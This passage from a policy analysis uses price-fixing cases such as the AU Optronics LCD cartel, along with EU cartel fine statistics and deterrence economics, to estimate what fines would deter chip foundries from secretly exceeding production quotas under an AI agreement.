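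The prosecutors also put Becker's argument before the judge. In *Declaration of Heather S. Tewksbury in Support of United States' Sentencing Memorandum*, one of them, Tewksbury (2012), submitted an article from *The Economist* that applied Becker's model to corporate fines. By the article's reasoning, if cartels' gains equal 20 percent of their revenue and authorities catch one cartel in three, a fine must be 60 percent of revenue to deter them. For AU Optronics that would have been $1.4 billion, well above the legal maximum.

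Judge Susan Illston fined AU Optronics $500 million for fixing LCD prices. She explained that the company had already paid to settle one lawsuit and faced others around the world (Elias, 2012, *Taiwan co. fined $500 million for LCD price fixing*). She was also unwilling to double the record for such a fine, or to fine AU Optronics more than the other seven cartel members combined (Reinhart, *AU Optronics Fined $500 Million in Closely Watched Criminal Price-Fixing Trial*). Those seven had pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $890 million in total.

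Fining similar offenders similar amounts is reasonable, but it has little to do with deterring the next one. Under the guidelines' assumption, AU Optronics gained about $234 million. A $500 million fine cancels that gain if the chance of punishment is at least 47 percent, while a $1 billion fine would have done so at 23 percent.

Most people seem not to consider the chance of detection when deciding on a punishment. Stelmokaitis (2026), in *Can Competition Fines Deter Infringers?*, cites research in which it did not affect the punishments people proposed, even when the researchers drew attention to it. Judges have more practice, but Illston's reported reasons did not mention it either. A quota law that relied on courts to multiply the gain by four or five might therefore have to require them to do so.

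AU Optronics could not have paid even $500 million at once. Its lawyer told the court that it had only $80 million in cash. An order to pay immediately would have led its lenders to demand repayment of $6.5 billion, which he said would have "killed" the company. Illston therefore let it pay in instalments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2012) required $125 million within 120 days and $125 million a year for the next three years, with interest.

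The judgment also put AU Optronics on probation for three years, during which it could not sell or transfer assets without permission and could dissolve only if its successors would owe the rest of the fine. Such conditions would have made it much harder for the German sausage makers to escape their fines. But probation begins only at sentencing, and a company under investigation may have moved its assets years earlier.

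The Star's *AU Optronics fined US$500mil in US for price fixing* (2012) reported that the company's shares rose by as much as 5 percent the morning after the sentence. Investors had evidently feared a larger fine, so a high legal maximum can have some deterrent effect even if the judge does not impose it. That effect will fade if companies learn that judges usually impose only half the maximum.

Illston gave the two executives three years in prison each, although prosecutors had asked for ten. She thought they had acted mainly because they sincerely believed they were helping a troubled industry. Executives who broke a chip quota to help their country might receive similar sympathy.

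### What the appeal decided

AU Optronics argued on appeal that the maximum fine should be twice its own gain, and that the judge should have subtracted what the other companies had paid. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments in *United States v. Hsiung* (2014). The offence was the conspiracy, so every member's gain counted, and nothing in the statute required a deduction for the others' fines.

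This reading would make the American maximum much more effective against companies that broke a quota together. Suppose a foundry, a chip designer and a memory maker gain $2 billion from a covert run. Each could be fined up to $4 billion, even if the foundry's own share of the gain was only $100 million. The maximum fines total $12 billion, so a 17 percent chance of punishment would make the expected fines equal the gain. For a foundry acting alone, that would take a 50 percent chance. If judges imposed only half the maximum, as Illston did, it would take a 33 percent chance for the three companies.

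The appeals court upheld the conviction because AU Optronics and its American subsidiary had sold $600 million of displays directly into the United States. It did not decide whether displays that reached the country inside other companies' products would have been enough. A foundry selling covert chips would probably avoid American customers, so an American quota law would need to cover chips made and sold abroad.

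It is hard to say whether the cartel as a whole was punished enough. The eight companies' fines came to $1.39 billion, nearly three times the gain that the jury found. If that was the full gain, the fines would deter as long as the chance of punishment was at least 36 percent. But the jury only had to find a minimum gain. According to Elias, about a third of the $74 billion in affected sales involved American companies, and a 10 percent gain on those sales would be about $2.5 billion. In that case, the fines would have been too small even if punishment were certain. Adding about $1.1 billion in settlements with customers would have brought the total roughly level with the gain.

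### Other fines on chip and display makers

Samsung paid the largest American fine in the memory cartel, $300 million, in 2005. Infineon, a German chipmaker, had pleaded guilty the year before. MLex's *U.S.A. v. Chi Mei Optoelectronics* (2010) records an agreed fine on Chi Mei, a Taiwanese display maker. The Department of Justice's *U.S.' Sentencing Memorandum* (2011) sets out a much smaller agreed fine on Samsung SDI, which had sold tubes for older computer monitors.

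| Company | Product | Year | American fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Memory chips | 2004 | $160 million |
| Hynix | Memory chips | 2005 | $185 million |
| Samsung | Memory chips | 2005 | $300 million |
| Chi Mei Optoelectronics | Displays | 2010 | $220 million |
| Samsung SDI | Display tubes | 2011 | $32 million |
| AU Optronics | Displays | 2012 | $500 million |

In 2010, the European Commission fined nine memory makers about €331 million in total for taking part in a cartel. It did not fine a tenth member, Micron, because Micron had reported the others. The same year, it fined Chi Mei €300 million and AU Optronics €116 million for their part in a display cartel, according to a press article that Tewksbury also submitted.

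Chipmakers have faced larger European fines for abusing market power. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 and Qualcomm €997 million in 2018, each less than 5 percent of the company's yearly turnover. The EU's General Court annulled both fines in 2022, and the Commission then fined Intel €376 million in 2023. A foundry with good lawyers could reasonably expect some chance of a similar result, which lowers p even after inspectors have caught it.

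Cartel fines on chipmakers have since become rare in Europe. The European Commission's *Cartels cases statistics* lists no decision against makers of processors or memory chips between 2017 and 2023. In the closest case, the Commission fined eight makers of capacitors, another electronic component, €254 million in 2018.

Total cartel fines in the United States were only $6 million in 2025, almost $3 billion less than a decade earlier, according to *2026 Global Cartel Forecast* (Buckland, Fresquez and colleagues, 2026). More than 4,000 people left the Department of Justice in 2025. In 2013, the American Antitrust Institute reported that antitrust fines had been at least $338 million every year since 2005.

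The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) puts antitrust fines in the countries it surveys at $7.7 billion in 2025, the highest total since 2021. A few big cases explain the increase, even though the number of decisions against companies fell from 341 to 279. A quota would probably last for years, so a foundry could wait until the government lost interest in enforcing it.

### Why prosecutors hesitate to endanger large companies

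Diamantis (2018) argues in *Clockwork Corporations* that prosecutors go easy on large companies because a conviction could destroy them. The standard cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, an American accounting firm that had over $9.3 billion in annual revenue and 85,000 employees when prosecutors charged it in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but by then nearly all its employees had gone.

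Conviction can destroy a company even when the fine does not, because for many companies it automatically brings other consequences, such as the loss of a licence or a ban on government contracts. Arthur Andersen, for example, did not collapse because of a fine. Prosecutors therefore often offer a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement, under which a company avoids conviction by accepting conditions, such as changes to its management. Diamantis reports at least one such deal for every conviction of a public company. About 11 percent of the deals did not require the company to accept responsibility.

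The penalties that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for a chipmaker that exceeds its quota include losing its licence. If TSMC automatically lost its licence on conviction, prosecutors would have a strong reason not to seek a conviction. The penalty is meant to strengthen the fine, but it could lead to a private settlement instead of a fine. It would be safer to let a regulator choose a smaller penalty, such as a cut in next year's quota.

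Diamantis would abolish corporate fines and have judges order reforms that make a company less likely to offend again. That might suit a company whose staff broke the law because nobody supervised them. It would not deter a foundry whose directors had planned a covert run, because the foundry would keep the profit unless the court also took it away.

The fear that convictions will destroy companies may also be exaggerated, since Hynix and AU Optronics both survived theirs. But no prosecutor would want to test this on a foundry as dominant as TSMC.

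### How close European fines come to the cap

Most European cartel fines are far below the legal maximum. The European Commission (2021) listed 361 fines under its 2006 guidelines, excluding companies that had received immunity. Of these, 199 were less than 1 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, and only 25 were between 9 and 10 percent.

These figures slightly understate the cap's effect because the Commission subtracts discounts for cooperation after applying the cap. A company that reached the cap and then got a 30 percent discount would appear in the figures at 7 percent. Even so, the cap cannot explain why most of the fines were low. Many of the companies probably sold so much else that even a severe fine on the affected product was a small share of their turnover.

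A specialised foundry would be more likely to reach the cap, but the Commission's usual practice is still a warning. A fine of 1 percent of TSMC's 2025 turnover would be $1.2 billion, about half of what a run of 5,000 wafers would earn at today's prices. Such a fine would not deter the run even if punishment were certain.

The Commission also reduces fines for companies in financial trouble. Mariniello, writing for VoxEU in 2013, found that it began to accept requests for these reductions only in 2008, during the financial crisis. In 2010, 45 percent of the companies it punished asked for a reduction, and slightly under a third of the requests succeeded. The Commission seems to have been more sceptical of these claims than American prosecutors were of Hynix's.

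### Whether European fines deter

Economists disagree about whether these fines are large enough. Connor and Lande think cartel penalties in general are far too small. In an earlier study, reported by PYMNTS, they estimated that the penalties a cartel could expect were only 9 to 21 percent of the level needed to deter it. In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011), Monnier and Combe compared the fines in 64 European cartel decisions from 1975 to 2009 with each cartel's estimated gain, and judged the fines moderate whatever the chance of detection.

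Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2015), in *Are cartel fines optimal?*, reached the more favourable conclusion that recent European fines were high enough to deter cartels in a significant number of cases. The disagreement is partly about how much a cartel gains and partly about how to account for the chance of detection.

Mariniello's calculations show how much depends on the estimated gain. Suppose a cartel's product costs $85 to make and would sell for $100 under competition. The cartel raises the price by 15 percent, and its customers buy 30 percent less. For every 100 units it used to sell, it now sells 70 at a profit of $30 each, so its profit rises from $1,500 to $2,100. The extra $600 is a little over 7 percent of its new sales. If it could raise the price by 30 percent and still sell 70 units, the extra profit would be $1,650, or 18 percent of sales.

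Mariniello applied both sets of assumptions to 63 fines. Under the cautious assumptions, 43 percent of the fines were smaller than the company's extra profit, and under the other set 81 percent were. Those companies would have profited from price-fixing even if they had been certain of being caught, so the result does not depend on any estimate of the chance of detection. The 63 companies may not be typical, because the Commission had published the necessary sales figures for only some of its cases.

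The chance of detection matters more when economists estimate how far a fine should exceed the gain. Suppose a cartel earns $10 million a year for six years. One method divides the full $60 million by a 15 percent chance of detection, giving a deterrent fine of $400 million. But 15 percent is a yearly estimate. Dividing one year's gain by that yearly chance, as for the regularly inspected foundry, gives a deterrent fine of only $67 million. A $100 million fine would be a quarter of the necessary amount by the first method and more than enough by the second.

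Under the yearly method, a fine smaller than a cartel's actual gain does not prove that price-fixing was a good bet. A cartel that survived for ten years earned $100 million, well above the $67 million fine, but its members could not have counted on such luck when they formed it.

Allain and colleagues also consider that cartel members can cheat one another. Fines make a cartel less valuable to its members, so the threat of its collapse deters cheating less. Even a fine too small to make membership unprofitable can therefore break up a cartel. This reasoning resembles Buccirossi and Spagnolo's argument for rewarding informers. The article by Allain and colleagues needed a corrigendum in 2016, so its exact results call for some care.

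The yearly method seems better in principle, but it can be too optimistic. Stelmokaitis notes that researchers have assumed detection rates from 10 to 33 percent, and that all admit they do not know how many cartels stay hidden. If the true rate were 5 percent a year, the deterrent fine in the example would be $200 million instead of $67 million, and an actual fine of $100 million would be too small by either method. The favourable conclusion is plausible for cartels that authorities have a fair chance of finding, but Connor and Lande are probably right about well-hidden ones.

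A study by Bos and colleagues found that illegal cartels had very small or very large overcharges less often than cartels in times and places where they were legal. This is some evidence that fines affect behaviour. Stelmokaitis, discussing the study, suggests that small overcharges are not worth the risk of a fine and that companies expect large ones to attract attention. A foundry might choose a covert run of moderate size for the same reasons.

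A company that is caught can also lose more than the fine. It may have to compensate its customers, and Stelmokaitis cites research in which the damage to a company's reputation was more than seven times its fine. That research was about false accounting, which harms the investors a company depends on. A foundry that made too many chips might suffer less damage to its reputation, because its customers might not mind.

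Long delays also weaken a fine. Mariniello estimated that a company joining a cartel could expect to pay its fine 10 to 20 years later, when the managers responsible might have retired. Halving the length of investigations would have raised the value of the average fine by about 10 percent. Inspectors already in a chip plant could probably build a case faster.

### How far price-fixing cases apply to quotas

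Price-fixing is a useful comparison because it is also a profitable offence by large manufacturers, and because several of the companies involved would be subject to a chip quota. But buyers would have no reason to sue over a covert wafer run, since it increases supply rather than restricting it as a cartel does.

Illston imposed only half of the maximum fine partly because of settlements with customers. A judge in a quota case would have no such settlements to take into account, but the fine would also have to deter violations without them. In the display cartel, settlements increased what the companies paid by about 80 percent.

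A foundry's gain would also be harder to establish. Stelmokaitis explains that authorities base fines on sales in practice because companies can alter their costs and profits more easily than their revenue. But a foundry that hid a covert run would have to hide the revenue too. Stelmokaitis agrees with Adnan Tokić, who proposed in a 2025 article on European fines that authorities consider the offender's gains and the victims' losses instead of sales. Cartel victims could help prove those losses, but a covert run has no such victims. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the gain from production records, memory deliveries and any chips they found.

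Deterring quota violations would require much larger fines than any in the table. At a 30 percent chance of punishment, the fine needed to deter a run of 5,000 wafers at today's price would be $7.7 billion, about 15 times what AU Optronics paid. Illston was reluctant even to double the previous record. A judge might be more willing to impose such a fine if the violation threatened an international agreement on AI, but we can't learn that from price-fixing cases.

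The American cases may also overstate how readily a foundry's own government would fine it. American courts fined only foreign companies for fixing the prices of memory chips and displays. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave it to Taiwan to fine TSMC, and Taiwan's economy depends on TSMC far more than the American economy ever depended on Hynix or AU Optronics.
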